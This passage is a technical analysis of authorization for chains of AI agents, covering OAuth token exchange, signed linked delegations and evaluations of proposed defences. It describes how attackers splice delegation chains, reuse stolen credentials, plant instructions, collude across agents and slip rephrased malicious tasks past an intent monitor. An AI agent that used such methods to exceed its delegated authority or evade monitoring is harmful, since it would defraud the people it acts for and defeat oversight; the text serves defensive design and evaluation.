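"May_act" doesn't show where the actor's credential came from either. An attacker who has copied Q's credential from a log passes the check, because Q is a permitted actor. Chhaya therefore recommends enforcing "may_act" and the audience match together, but the attacker still passes both if S's token has Q as its audience. Preventing this requires proof that Q itself is taking part, such as a fresh signature with Q's private key.

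### A policy check at each exchange

A server can require approval each time an agent requests a new partner. In Dissanayaka's procedure, S asks the server for permission to use R. The server checks a rule, such as whether R belongs to a highly trusted group, or notifies the director and waits for her answer. If the rule or the director allows the request, the server issues a token that only R can exchange.

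This suits agents that find their partners at run time, and it stops S from asking for a token with R as the audience. Whether the splice succeeds depends on the rule. "R is a trusted agent" would allow it, since R can be trusted to pay for repairs. Stopping it would take a rule such as "Agents working on the director's purchases may pay only through Q."

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol based on this idea in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*. Before issuing a token, the server must confirm that the delegating agent's token is valid and permits delegation, that the new scope is no wider than the old one, and that the receiving agent is authentic and active. They recommend asking for the user's approval when an agent is new to her, the delegation crosses into another organisation's systems, or the operation is risky, such as a financial transaction. A standing authorisation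 can remove the need to ask.

In the purchase, the director would probably get a request at every step unless she had given such an authorisation in advance. She would see the receiving agent's identity, the scope and a summary of the operation. The agent that wants to delegate makes the proposal, so an attacker who controls S may well influence the summary. A director who reads "pay for the selected drill" and doesn't notice the name R will approve the splice herself.

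Chhaya lists the operational drawbacks. Every step needs a round trip to the server, which adds delay. If the server fails, agents can't delegate to each other, so the firm needs a much more dependable server than it would for logins alone. Agents with a poor connection can't use the method, although tokens that a verifier can check offline may suit them.

Checking a delegation during the exchange also doesn't revoke tokens that agents already hold. Chhaya warns about refresh tokens in particular, which let an agent obtain a new access token without sending the subject and actor tokens again. S could keep renewing its access after the director withdrew her consent, unless the server checked the delegation at each renewal. Lombardo replied that RFC 8693 already says refresh tokens are not typical in an exchange, and that servers have other ways to check for revocation.

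### Signed receipts for each step

McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, proposes that a server sign a separate receipt whenever it adds an actor. The token for the purchase would then contain three:

| Receipt | Actor | Hash of the previous receipt |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | P | None |
| r₂ | S | SHA-256(r₁) |
| r₃ | Q | SHA-256(r₂) |

SHA-256 is a function that turns any text into a short value, called a hash, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. If someone replaces r₁ after the server has signed r₂, the hash in r₂ won't match the replacement. The supplier checks the three signatures, the two hashes, and whether the actors in the receipts match those in the token.

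These receipts would not have stopped the attack on the purchase. The server, not the agents, signs them, so a server that accepts S's token with R's credential will also sign a receipt for R. Receipts help when several servers handle the chain in turn, because a later server can't rewrite what an earlier one recorded without being detected. Chhaya, who also suggested receipts, distinguishes them from a check at the exchange. The check prevents a splice, while receipts prove afterwards that a server authorised each step. That proof has value only if the server decided whether to authorise the step.

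Two other proposals in Chhaya's write-up have the same limitation. He suggests that servers register a hash of each complete chain, but an honest server would register the spliced chain just as it would a real one. He also suggests checking for steps that widen the scope. The spliced token keeps S's €2,000 limit, so this check does not detect the splice.

Receipts can also be spliced into the wrong chain. McGuinness requires only the newest receipt to have the same subject as the token, because different organisations may use different identifiers for the same person. He warns that a receipt from an unrelated person's chain could therefore fit if the actor is the same. For instance, if P also buys furniture for the maintenance manager, a server with lax checks could accept the receipt from that job as evidence that P worked for the director. A service that must be certain of the subject should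 require the same identifier throughout the chain, or a trusted table that maps one identifier to another.

A receipt can specify which token it belongs to, which helps detect a transplanted receipt. But the supplier holds only the newest token, so it can't check older receipts this way. McGuinness adds that valid receipts don't prove that the current token's scope, audience or expiry time applied when a server signed the earlier receipts.

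### Records that the agents sign

If the agents also sign, the server's statement is no longer the only evidence of a delegation. In Liu and colleagues' design, the token records each delegation, including the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the time. The server must sign the record. The delegating agent's signature is recommended, but operators who are willing to trust the server alone can leave it out.

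With both signatures, a thief who copies S's token can't forge a record of S delegating to R, because the thief lacks S's private key. An attacker who controls S can still use its key, so the server's policy has to catch that case.

The signatures don't cover everything that a splice could change. Liu and colleagues' list of the fields that each signature protects includes neither a hash of the previous record nor the user's identity. A signature can also cover a reference to the user's original consent, but a minimal deployment may omit this reference. Suppose S has genuinely delegated to Q twice, once for the director and once for the maintenance manager. Without the reference, the signatures on the two records don't show which record belongs to which user, so a faulty or dishonest server could put the manager's record in the director's chain. The signature on the finished token prevents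 anyone else from making the swap later.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, which combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In the "declared" profiles, the server asserts that the chain is continuous, and recipients have to trust that assertion. In the "verified" profiles, each agent also signs a proof that covers the workflow's identifier, the state of the chain so far, the actors the agent can see and the next recipient.

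Under a verified profile, an attacker with a copy of R's credential would still need R's signature on a proof for the director's purchase to make the splice. The proofs R signed for repairs would not work because they contain a different workflow identifier. If the attacker controls both S and R, both signatures will be genuine and the evidence will look valid.

The disclosure levels address an objection from Lombardo and others that a full history reveals past dealings. The firm may not want the supplier to know which sourcing agent it uses. A server can show the whole chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor. But the supplier can't refuse orders that passed through S if it can't see S, so Prasad and colleagues require sufficient disclosure wherever a decision depends on the path.

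These profiles also reverse the rule in RFC 8693 for tokens that use them, making the visible nested actors authoritative. A valid token still proves only one path. The server may have issued other tokens from the same earlier state, and this token would contain no record of them.

### Chains that cross organisations

So far the supplier has accepted tokens from the firm's server. If it accepts tokens only from its own server, Q needs an extra step. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes one. Q exchanges its token at the firm's server for a signed grant addressed to the supplier's server, then presents the grant there and receives a token for the supplier's ordering service. The two servers must already trust each other, typically because the supplier has stored the public key of the firm's server.

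Two of the recommendations limit misuse. The grant should be addressed to a single server, which prevents the supplier's server from using it elsewhere. The firm's server should check, where it can, that Q is entitled to present the subject token, so that a thief can't use a stolen token to gain access at another company.

The design does not carry a verifiable history from end to end. Suppose Q orders through an online marketplace, which passes the request to the supplier. The firm's server issues a grant to the marketplace's server, which issues another to the supplier's server. In an *ietf last call Opsdir review*, Bing Liu (2026) asked whether the last server has to confirm only its neighbour's statement or the earlier ones too. He marked the draft "Not Ready".

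Pieter Kasselman, one of the draft's editors, replied that chaining repeats a single step. Each server evaluates only the grant from the domain immediately before it. The grant may include information about earlier steps, but whether it does and how the server uses it depend on policy. He said experience with implementations shows that the approach works. Liu accepted the explanation and asked for clearer wording, which the editors added.

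Kasselman's evidence shows that tokens can cross several organisations this way, but not that the supplier could detect a splice at the firm. Detecting such a splice isn't a goal of the draft. If the firm's server signed a false history and the marketplace copied it into its own grant, the supplier would see a valid signature from a marketplace it trusts. Chhaya raises the same problem for audience matching, where the supplier can't verify that the firm's server compared the two tokens.

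Each server may also change the token's contents. The director may have a different identifier at the marketplace, and the marketplace may remove earlier actors for privacy. Schwenkschuster and colleagues allow these changes and leave the format open. Liu, Zhu and colleagues offer their delegation records as one possible format, which would let the supplier check who signed the earlier steps.

### Where the drafts stand in late 2026

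Most of these remedies exist only as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire within six months unless their authors renew them. Anyone can submit a draft, and posting one doesn't mean that the IETF supports it.

| Draft | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| McGuinness, actor receipts | Server-signed, linked receipts | Individual draft with experimental status intended; the April 2026 version expires on 29 October |
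| Liu and colleagues, delegation chain | Policy check and user approval; records signed by the server and optionally the agent | Individual draft; the June 2026 version expires on 8 December |
| Prasad and colleagues, actor chains | Server assertions or proofs signed by each agent | Individual draft, moved from another working group's name to OAuth's; the June 2026 version expires on 17 December |
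| Schwenkschuster and colleagues, identity chaining | Single-audience grants between domains | Working-group draft, in the queue for publication as a standard on 21 August 2026 |

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is a companion draft that supplies the format for McGuinness's receipts. It gives each actor an identifier together with the organisation that assigned it, so that two agents called Q at different firms can't be confused. McGuinness recommends that, in sensitive cases, services check whether this actor may act for this subject. That check would catch the pairing of the director with R if the supplier knew which pairs the firm allows. The draft treats "may_act" as an optional input and leaves the approval policy to each deployment. Its April version expires on 1 November 2026.

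Lombardo wanted rules about chains to go in the draft on agents acting for users. In March 2026 Chhaya judged that the draft handled a single step from user to agent well but did not yet cover longer chains or "may_act". Dissanayaka had described the audience match and the consent step as improvements under evaluation.

Identity chaining is much closer to ordinary use. The IETF's document history for *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026) lists implementations or building blocks from Keycloak, Okta, Auth0, Ping Identity and WSO2. These products can carry authority between organisations, but support for the draft doesn't mean they check the earlier steps in a chain.

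A firm can already prevent the splice in the purchase without a new standard. RFC 8693 lets a server refuse any exchange on policy grounds, so the firm can require a matching audience, enforce "may_act" and demand a fresh signature from the new actor. The supplier can't tell from an ordinary exchanged token whether the firm's server made these checks, so it has to ask the firm or require them in their contract.

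## Signatures that tie each delegation to the one before

If each party in the purchase signs its own delegation, the supplier no longer has to rely on an authorization server's account of who delegated to whom. Q can give the supplier the signed delegations, and the supplier can check how each one connects to the one before. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, describes this check step by step.

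The main addition is that each delegation contains a hash of the one before it, its parent. If k(i) is the private key that matches the public key K(i), delegation i looks like this:

```
D(i) = [ hash(D(i−1)), K(i), scope(i), expiry(i) ]
signature(i) = sign( k(i−1), D(i) )
```

The director's delegation has no parent, so it contains no hash. The full chain in the purchase might be:

| Delegation | Parent hash | Recipient's key | Limit | Expiry | Signer |
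|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | K1 (P) | €10,000 | 18:00 | The director |
| 2 | Hash of delegation 1 | K2 (S) | €2,000 | 16:00 | P |
| 3 | Hash of delegation 2 | K3 (Q) | €500 | 14:00 | S |

Q sends all three to the supplier with its order for €480. The supplier already has K0, the director's public key. It makes eight checks and refuses the order at the first failure:

1. K0 verifies the signature on delegation 1, K1 the one on delegation 2, and K2 the one on delegation 3.
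2. The hashes of delegations 1 and 2 match the hashes inside delegations 2 and 3.
3. The chain is no longer than the director allowed.
4. Each scope lies within its parent's scope.
5. No delegation has expired, and none lasts longer than its parent.
6. Q makes a fresh signature on the order, and K3 verifies it.
7. None of the three delegations appears on the revocation list.
8. The order lies within the last scope, since €480 is less than €500.

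The supplier can do all this without contacting the firm, as long as it has a recent copy of the revocation list.

The fourth check fails if a delegation omits a limit set in the one before it. Suppose P allows S to buy only from German suppliers, and S leaves this condition out of its delegation to Q. The supplier must refuse the order, because Q's delegation would otherwise allow it to buy from suppliers in any country. The supplier must also refuse if its software doesn't recognise a kind of limit.

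*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) treats omitted conditions the same way and also requires scopes to match character for character. Under that rule, "workshop supplies" does not include "power tools", so the director would have to list power tools by name. Asor permits wildcards, which are more convenient but require every supplier to implement the same matching rules.

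### Where a splice and a wider limit fail

Suppose S also buys parts for the maintenance manager and has delegated €500 to Q for that job. To charge the director instead, Q takes S's delegation from the manager's chain and places it under delegation 2. S's signature is genuine, the keys match, and €500 is within €2,000. Only the hash is wrong, because S's delegation contains the hash of its parent in the manager's chain. Q can't correct the hash without invalidating S's signature.

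The splice from the token-exchange attack can't be done here with a copy of R's credential, because the supplier requires a fresh signature from R. But an attacker who controls both agents passes all eight checks, so the director's delegation still has to restrict whom S may appoint.

A widened limit fails one of two checks. If S delegates €5,000 to Q, the signatures and hashes are valid, but the amount exceeds the €2,000 S received. If S instead edits P's delegation to read €10,000, P's signature no longer verifies.

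The supplier has to compare each delegation with the one before it. Suppose Q accepts the €5,000 from S and delegates €4,000 of it to a helper. A supplier that compared only the last two delegations would find them correct and accept an order for €4,000. Hassan's draft includes a similar test chain, in which a middle agent adds permission to create bookings and the last agent drops it. A correct verifier rejects the whole chain, even though the final permission is harmless.

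Asor's August draft requires a trusted root key to verify the signature on the first delegation, but it doesn't specify which key must verify the others. It has to be the key in the parent delegation, as in the list above. Otherwise, anyone who has seen delegation 2 could compute its hash, write a delegation to his own agent with delegation 2 as the parent, and sign it with his own key. The hash and the scope would both be correct. The specification should state this rule because it describes a security check, even though a careful programmer would probably add it.

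### What a valid chain proves

If the eight checks succeed, the supplier can conclude that:

- Someone with the director's private key granted €10,000 to the holder of K1.
- Someone with P's key passed on €2,000 of exactly that authority, and someone with S's key passed on €500 of the €2,000.
- Someone with Q's key signed this order, which lies within all three limits.

The hashes also prove that the text of delegation 1 existed before P signed delegation 2. However, Asor's hash leaves out the parent's signature, so P could have drafted delegation 1, signed delegation 2, and only then obtained the director's signature on delegation 1.

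These conclusions assume that nobody has stolen a private key or broken the algorithms, that the supplier's clock and revocation list are accurate, and that its software makes every check and interprets the scopes as the firm does. Above all, they assume that K0 belongs to the director and that she is entitled to commit the money, and the hashes do not help to establish either.

Linking doesn't solve the problem of running totals either, and Asor leaves the issuing systems to limit how many delegations S makes from its €2,000. Hassan has each verifier count the write operations (requests that change something) it has accepted under one root delegation. The verifier identifies the chain by a hash of the root's signature, so S can't reset the count by delegating again. But verifiers don't share their counts, so ten suppliers could together accept ten times the limit, and the counts don't track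 how many euros are spent.

### SPKI, macaroons, Biscuit and UCAN

The idea of delegating from key to key is much older than AI agents. Asor traces it to the Simple Public Key Infrastructure (SPKI), which the IETF described in 1999. An SPKI certificate has five parts: the issuer's key, the recipient's key, whether the recipient may delegate further, the authority, and the period of validity. A verifier combines two neighbouring certificates into one:

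```
(K0, K1, yes, A1, V1) + (K1, K2, yes, A2, V2)
    → (K0, K2, yes, A1 ∩ A2, V1 ∩ V2)
```

The symbol ∩ means the overlap. If P tried to grant S €20,000 out of its €10,000, the verifier would calculate S's authority as €10,000 and continue, whereas Asor and Hassan would reject the chain. SPKI certificates also contain no parent hash. Any certificate issued by K2 can follow any certificate issued to K2, so Q could move S's delegation from the manager's chain to the director's.

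Macaroons, which date from 2014, use an HMAC instead of signatures. The firm's server has a secret k and creates a token with an identifier. Each holder can then add a condition:

```
s(0) = HMAC(k, identifier)
s(i) = HMAC(s(i−1), condition(i))
```

The token contains the identifier, all the conditions and only the latest value of s. When S adds "at most €500", it uses the value it received as the key to compute the next value, and passes only the new value to Q. Q can't recover the earlier value, so it can't remove the condition. Adding "at most €5,000" doesn't raise the limit, because every earlier condition still applies.

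A service verifies a macaroon by recalculating the whole series from k. The supplier could do this only if the firm gave it k, which would also let it create macaroons of its own. *AIP* and Asor both reject macaroons for this reason. Macaroons suit a firm that checks its own tokens, but a stranger such as the supplier would have to send the token back to the firm to be checked. A macaroon also doesn't record who added a condition, unless the condition itself includes that.

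Biscuit keeps the macaroon's append-only structure but uses public keys. The root issuer signs the first block, which contains a new public key, and includes the matching private key in the token. The holder signs the next block with this private key, then replaces it with a new one. Anyone with the root's public key can verify the resulting token. The signature on an added block proves that somebody who held the token added it, but not which agent did. Identifying the agent requires a separate signature from that agent.

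In UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks), each party signs a token that identifies the issuer and the recipient by decentralised identifiers, which can encode their public keys. *AIP* objects that UCAN places each token inside the next, so the total size grows quadratically with the length of the chain. This applies to older versions of UCAN, but newer ones refer to the parent token by its hash.

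| Construction | Who can verify a chain | Does it show who added each step? |
|---|---|---|
| SPKI | Anyone with the root's public key | Yes, by key |
| Macaroons | Anyone with the root secret, who can then also create tokens | No |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the root's public key | Only with an extra signature |
| UCAN | Anyone with the root's public key | Yes, by key |

### Parent delegations that stay valid

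Q has to show delegations 1 and 2 to the supplier, so it holds copies of both. If anyone holding these copies could use them, Q could leave out delegation 3 and spend S's €2,000. Macaroons and Biscuit prevent this by removing the old secret when a holder adds a step.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, June 2026) proposed a format in which an agent derives a narrower token without contacting the issuer. Neil replied on the OAuth working group's mailing list that the parent tokens remain valid. As far as he could tell, only the last token required proof of possession, so he asked what would stop an agent from replaying an earlier token in the chain.

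Asor requires proof of possession for every delegation, so Q can't use its copy of delegation 2. But S can still spend the full €2,000 after delegating €500 to Q. Hassan acknowledges the same problem and offers no solution within the token.

### Size, revocation and privacy

*AIP* reports that each further delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to a chain based on Biscuit. A chain as long as the one in the purchase takes up about 1,200 to 1,300 bytes, depending on the software, and takes less than half a millisecond to verify. In ten runs with two agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average of 2,749. These tests all ran on one computer, so the figures leave out network delays, but the cryptography clearly takes little time compared with the language model.

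Signatures that resist quantum computers would be larger. Asor permits one such algorithm, ML-DSA, whose smallest signatures are 2,420 bytes. The three signatures in the purchase would total about 9,700 bytes once encoded as text, which is more than the 8 kilobytes that many web servers accept in a request header.

Revocation is a bigger problem, because a supplier that checks offline learns that a delegation has been revoked only when it next refreshes its revocation list. Asor recommends that delegations near the end of a chain last only seconds or minutes. *AIP* recommends less than an hour and lets issuers publish revocation lists, but its software doesn't check these lists. Hassan's scheme has no revocation and relies on expiry.

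*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) gives up offline checking to fix this. A delegation server issues every token, stores the user's real credentials, and makes each call on the agent's behalf. When the user revokes a delegation, the server immediately stops honouring everything derived from it. In the purchase, the firm's server would place the order and Q would never deal with the supplier directly, but no agent could buy anything if the server went down.

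The September revision of Asor's IETF draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), describes offline checking as complementary to an online server. A supplier could check a €480 order offline and ask the firm's server about anything over €5,000.

Linked delegations also reveal more than the supplier needs. To check that each scope is narrower than the last, the supplier has to see that the director authorised €10,000 and that S has €2,000 available. A supplier that knows its customer's budget has less reason to offer a discount. *AIP* also requires every delegation to include an explanation of its purpose, from which the supplier may learn what the firm is planning.

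The keys create a different privacy problem: if Q uses the same key everywhere, two suppliers can compare records and recognise Q. Sweeney recommends a new key for each session, and Hassan requires an identifier that differs between services. However, an auditor wants a stable identifier to follow Q's actions over time, and Hassan records this conflict as unresolved.

### What the attack tests measured

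*AIP*, published in March 2026, includes the most often quoted attack test of a linked chain. The test ran six attacks 100 times each against the paper's own protocol, plain signed tokens (JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs), and unsigned messages.

| Attack | *AIP* rejected | Plain JWT rejected | Unsigned rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the delegated scope | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Delegating more times than the root allowed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
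| Presenting an expired token | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Checking a token against an unrelated key | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Delegating without giving a reason | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Altering a character in the token | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total out of 600 | 600 | 400 | 0 |

As evidence, the 600 successful tests are closer to six, because these checks are deterministic. A program that rejects an expired token once will reject it another 99 times.

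The comparison with plain tokens is also weaker than it looks. Plain JWTs missed two attacks because they don't limit the number of delegations or require a reason. A developer could add a depth field to a JWT and have the service check it. The rule about reasons only requires that the field isn't empty, so an attacker could pass by writing "purchase".

In a separate test, the author tried 100 times to widen a delegation beyond its parent by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry. Both versions of the software rejected every attempt. This test is better evidence for attenuation because it directly tests the link between two delegations.

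Neither test has one agent add a delegation in another agent's name. *AIP* specifies that each agent signs with its own key, but in its worked example the server fetches only the root's public key before it checks the signatures. Plain Biscuit needs only that key because the token supplies the other public keys. A test in which Q adds a step labelled as S's would show whether the software checks the agents' own keys.

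*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, January 2026) proposes a signed record called a Delegation Grant. Each grant specifies the issuer, the recipient, the scope, any constraints and the key the recipient must use. A verifier accepts a chain of grants if every signature is valid, no grant has a broader scope than the one before it, none has expired or been revoked, and the chain leads back to a trusted root.

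The required fields don't include a parent hash, so they wouldn't prevent Q from moving S's grant to the director's chain. An optional feature could prevent this if the firm records a hash of the complete chain on a blockchain and the verifier rejects any chain without a matching record. This works only if the firm doesn't record the spliced chain too.

Saavedra Martinez generated 1,200 requests with up to three delegations each. The verifier handled each request in 58.6 milliseconds on average, and each further delegation added about 14 milliseconds. Checking the blockchain record added about 24 milliseconds, but the "blockchain" was a file on the same computer, so checking a real one could take much longer.

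The 1,200 requests all had valid signatures and properly narrowed scopes, so they show that the verifier accepts good chains but provide little evidence about security. A smaller set of tests covered bad chains, including ones with altered signatures, widened scopes and untrusted issuers. The prototype also skipped the signature check for one of its two credential formats because the author had not connected a library that could perform it.

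### A central service that signs every step

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, published in April 2026, links delegations by hash but doesn't have the agents sign them. An agent asks a central service for permission to delegate, and the service issues this token:

```
τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h_p, t_exp, sig)
```

In the token, src and dst are the delegating and receiving agents, σ is the scope, and ι represents the meaning of the task as text and as a list of numbers. The other fields are the compliance policies (π), the parent's hash (h_p), the expiry time (t_exp) and the service's signature (sig). The prototype uses an HMAC for this signature, so the supplier would have to ask the service whether a token is genuine. The token also contains no proof from S that it agreed to delegate.

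Patil's service is meant to enforce seven properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1, authority narrowing | A delegation permits nothing that its parent did not |
| P2, intent preservation | The agent's task is consistent with the user's original request |
| P3, policy preservation | The original compliance rules apply at every step |
| P4, forensic reconstruction | An auditor can follow the hashes from any action back to the user |
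| P5, cascade containment | An agent can take only a limited number of actions after the service detects a violation |
| P6, scope-action conformance | An agent can make only the API calls listed for its scope |
| P7, output conformance | An agent can return only the permitted types of output |

P2 relies on a language model that compares two texts, so it can be wrong. The other six are fixed rules, and Patil checked them in a formal model of the design and found no violation in about 2.7 million states. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other, but it doesn't rule out a bug in the software that applies them.

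The design considers seven adversaries:

- An outsider who plants instructions in text that an agent reads.
- An attacker who controls one agent.
- Someone who intercepts messages between agents.
- An agent that tries to gain more authority by delegating.
- An agent that gradually changes the task.
- Two or more agents that collude through a side channel.
- An attacker who exploits the boundary between two protocols.

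Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks. It stopped all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 legitimate requests. The allow-list for API calls (P6) stopped 130 attacks on its own, and the allow-list for outputs (P7) stopped the other 20. The result is mostly evidence for allow-lists, because neither list needs a linked chain and the two would protect a single agent equally well.

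The intent check did much worse on its own, missing 20 of 23 malicious tasks that Patil had rephrased to sound innocent. Patil acknowledges that an agent would get past all three checks if it made a permitted call, returned a permitted output and described its purpose in harmless terms.

*SentinelAgent* is inconsistent about collusion. A table credits P4 to P7 with defending against colluding agents, but the text leaves collusion to future work and lists side channels among the unsolved problems. No attack category in the benchmark is specifically about collusion. The design also assumes that at least one agent in every chain is honest. At most, P4 helps an auditor find out afterwards which agents took part, and P5 to P7 limit what each agent can do.

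Patil states that the same person designed the defence and the benchmark, and that the benchmark used attack categories the defence could catch. In a further test, the defence also stopped all 45 attacks of other kinds, such as changing the capitalisation of an address. Patil calls this red-team test independent but doesn't identify any outside testers.

### No test with a false root issuer

In all three evaluations, the authors tested their own systems against attacks they chose. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it means the attacks mostly correspond to rules the authors had already written, and none involves a root issuer whom the verifier trusts by mistake.

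The closest test in *AIP* checks a token against an unrelated key, so the signature fails. Saavedra Martinez tests unknown and untrusted issuers, which the verifier has already been told to refuse. Patil's chains begin with a user the central service has already accepted. Asor's draft comes with test chains that a verifier must reject, but these cover faults such as widened scopes, spliced parents and revoked delegations.

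A tester could easily run the missing test by putting a fraudster's key on the verifier's list of trusted keys under the firm's name. Each of these designs would accept a delegation chain signed with that key, because each starts by trusting the keys on that list.

*AIP* comes closest to this problem when it considers an attacker who takes over a web domain. An organisation publishes its public key there in an identity document, which it signs with the matching private key. *AIP* claims a forged document would fail the signature check unless the attacker had the organisation's private key. But the attacker can put his own public key in the document and sign it with his own private key, and the signature will verify. Only a supplier that had saved the old key would notice the change, and the supplier here has never dealt with the firm before.

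Hassan requires the verifier to get the root key from a trusted source it configured in advance, never from the message itself. This prevents an attacker from supplying his own key along with the order. It also makes that source a central point of trust, since a false entry in it would affect every supplier that uses it.

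## Collusion among issuers and agents

A false key can get onto the supplier's list of trusted keys by mistake or because someone the supplier trusts knowingly vouched for it. The second case produces a collusive chain, in which every signature is genuine but the signers cooperate to claim authority that none of them had. Nobody has to steal a key or alter a token, so the supplier's checks on signatures, hashes and scopes all pass.

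Collusion takes four forms:

- An issuer knowingly certifies a false mandate. An accountant signs a credential stating that his friend may commit €10,000 of the firm's money. The friend delegates to agents of his own, and the supplier ships goods that the firm refuses to pay for.
- Sham issuers vouch for one another. A fraudster invents a firm, a chamber of commerce and two trade associations, gives each a key, and has the other three endorse the firm.
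- Agents pool permissions that the firm meant to keep apart. The firm lets S add companies to its list of approved suppliers and lets Q pay companies on the list, but no agent may do both. Someone who controls S and Q has S add a company he owns and Q pay it.
- Parties create or backdate a delegation to excuse an act. Q places an order on Monday without any authority. When an auditor asks about it on Friday, the director, P and S sign three delegations dated Monday.

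Linking the delegations by hash doesn't help with the last case, because cooperating signers can produce the whole chain on Friday in the right order. Patil's design assumes that every chain has at least one honest agent, and this one may have none.

### Why counting signatures fails

Suppose the supplier accepts a new customer once three other issuers have endorsed it. The argument that signatures alone can't make this rule safe has three premises:

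1. A valid signature shows which key signed a statement. It doesn't show who holds the key or whether the statement is true.
2. Keys cost almost nothing. An ordinary laptop can generate thousands of them in a minute.
3. The supplier knows nothing about the signers except their keys.

One person with three keys can therefore satisfy the rule. If the supplier asks for 30 endorsements instead, that person can generate 27 more keys.

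The accountant's false mandate needs only the first premise. Even if the supplier has known him for years and got his key from a reliable source, he can still sign a false mandate with that key. The sham issuers succeed only if all three premises hold, so the supplier can stop them by making identities hard to create or by learning something about the signers besides their keys.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, proved a more general result about sham identities. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, which may store copies of a file on several strangers' computers so that no single stranger can destroy it. The copies protect the file only if the computers belong to different people, and in a Sybil attack one party poses as many.

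His model makes some assumptions that favor the defender. Messages always arrive, and everyone can use unbreakable public-key cryptography. But participants know each other only through messages, and no central authority certifies identities. A participant can test newcomers directly, for instance by making each one solve a hard puzzle within a time limit. It can also accept any newcomer that q already accepted identities vouch for.

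A direct test limits an attacker to the number of identities his resources can support, so someone with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, he can reuse the same computer for each and pass as any number of participants.

Vouching adds a further weakness. Let F be the set of attackers, |F| their number, and r the resources of the least capable participant. They can introduce an unlimited number of false identities if either of these holds:

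```
|F| ≥ q
resources(F) ≥ (q + |F|) · r
```

With q = 3, a single attacker needs the resources of four minimal participants. He gets three identities through the direct test, then uses them to vouch for as many more as he likes.

Douceur concludes that a system without a central authority is safe only if all participants have nearly identical resources, everyone validates all identities at the same time, and more vouchers are required than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They are even less realistic for the supplier, since new customers arrive one at a time and a real chamber of commerce won't solve puzzles on request.

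The proof doesn't apply if an authority ties identities to distinct parties, and the supplier may well have one, such as a company register. It also concerns only whether two identities belong to different parties, so it doesn't cover lies by an accountant whom everyone can identify.

### The price of k endorsements

If c is the price of one accepted identity, then a rule that requires k endorsements costs an attacker

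```
cost = k · c
```

With k = 3, a fraudster who wants €480 worth of goods makes a profit as long as c is below €160. If he can use the same identities for 20 such orders before anyone notices, he gets €9,600 worth of goods and makes a profit as long as c is below €3,200. The supplier can raise k, but then every honest new customer also has to find more endorsements.

The formula gives the price of the first false customer, but if accepted customers may endorse others, the next hundred cost nothing extra, as in Douceur's proof. The supplier can prevent this by counting only endorsements from issuers it has checked itself. The attacker will also choose the cheapest way to get an identity, so c may be what a real issuer charges to lend its key.

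*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a price of this kind in a live system. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, and it lets anyone except an agent's owner or operator rate the agent. The study covers the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Median cost of one rating | Cost of ten ratings |
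|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | $0.055 | $0.55 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | $0.0042 | $0.042 |
| Base | 90.6% | $0.0027 | $0.027 |

The last column is k · c for k = 10, excluding the small cost of setting up each new account. An attacker rarely needs ten ratings, since one top rating was enough on every chain to raise the median agent's score above 90 out of 100. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of that rating.

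Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same first source of funds. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because unrelated customers of one exchange may also share a source. The ratings more clearly lack supporting evidence, since at least 98.7% of them on each chain came without a declared payment or task. These are ratings, not delegations, but a supplier that accepted issuers because of such scores would be counting the keys that rated them, and one party can control many keys.

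### Endorsements from verified issuers

If the supplier counts only issuers with verified identities, a new key is worthless on its own and c becomes the cost of passing the identity check. This stops a fraudster who invents a chamber of commerce by generating a key. If the supplier requires two endorsements, the check also makes a false mandate harder to obtain, because a second verified issuer has to lie too. But two verified issuers can still have the same owner.

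Issuers that present themselves as independent can have the same owner, as happened with two certificate authorities, WoSign in China and StartCom in Israel. Certificate authorities are companies that sign certificates telling browsers which public key belongs to which website. *CA/WoSign Issues*, an incident record by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, states that WoSign completed its purchase of StartCom on 1 November 2015. WoSign didn't disclose the change of ownership, and Mozilla believes this broke its rules. WoSign later called the purchase an "equity investment" and described the companies as independent, although its chief executive was StartCom's sole director.

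As technical evidence, Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* reports that in December 2015 StartCom's certificates began to carry serial numbers with the same odd pattern as WoSign's. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the weekend in Israel, to Saturday and Sunday.

If one owner controls two issuers, a supplier that requires endorsements from both is relying on the same owner twice. Checking each issuer's identity doesn't help, because both are real companies. The supplier needs to know who controls each issuer and when that changes. A trust registry, a maintained list of recognised issuers, could record this, but only if the issuers report it or someone investigates. Two issuers with separate owners can still agree to lie.

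### Public logs

A public append-only log shows outsiders what an issuer has signed. The supplier could refuse any credential or delegation that isn't in the log.

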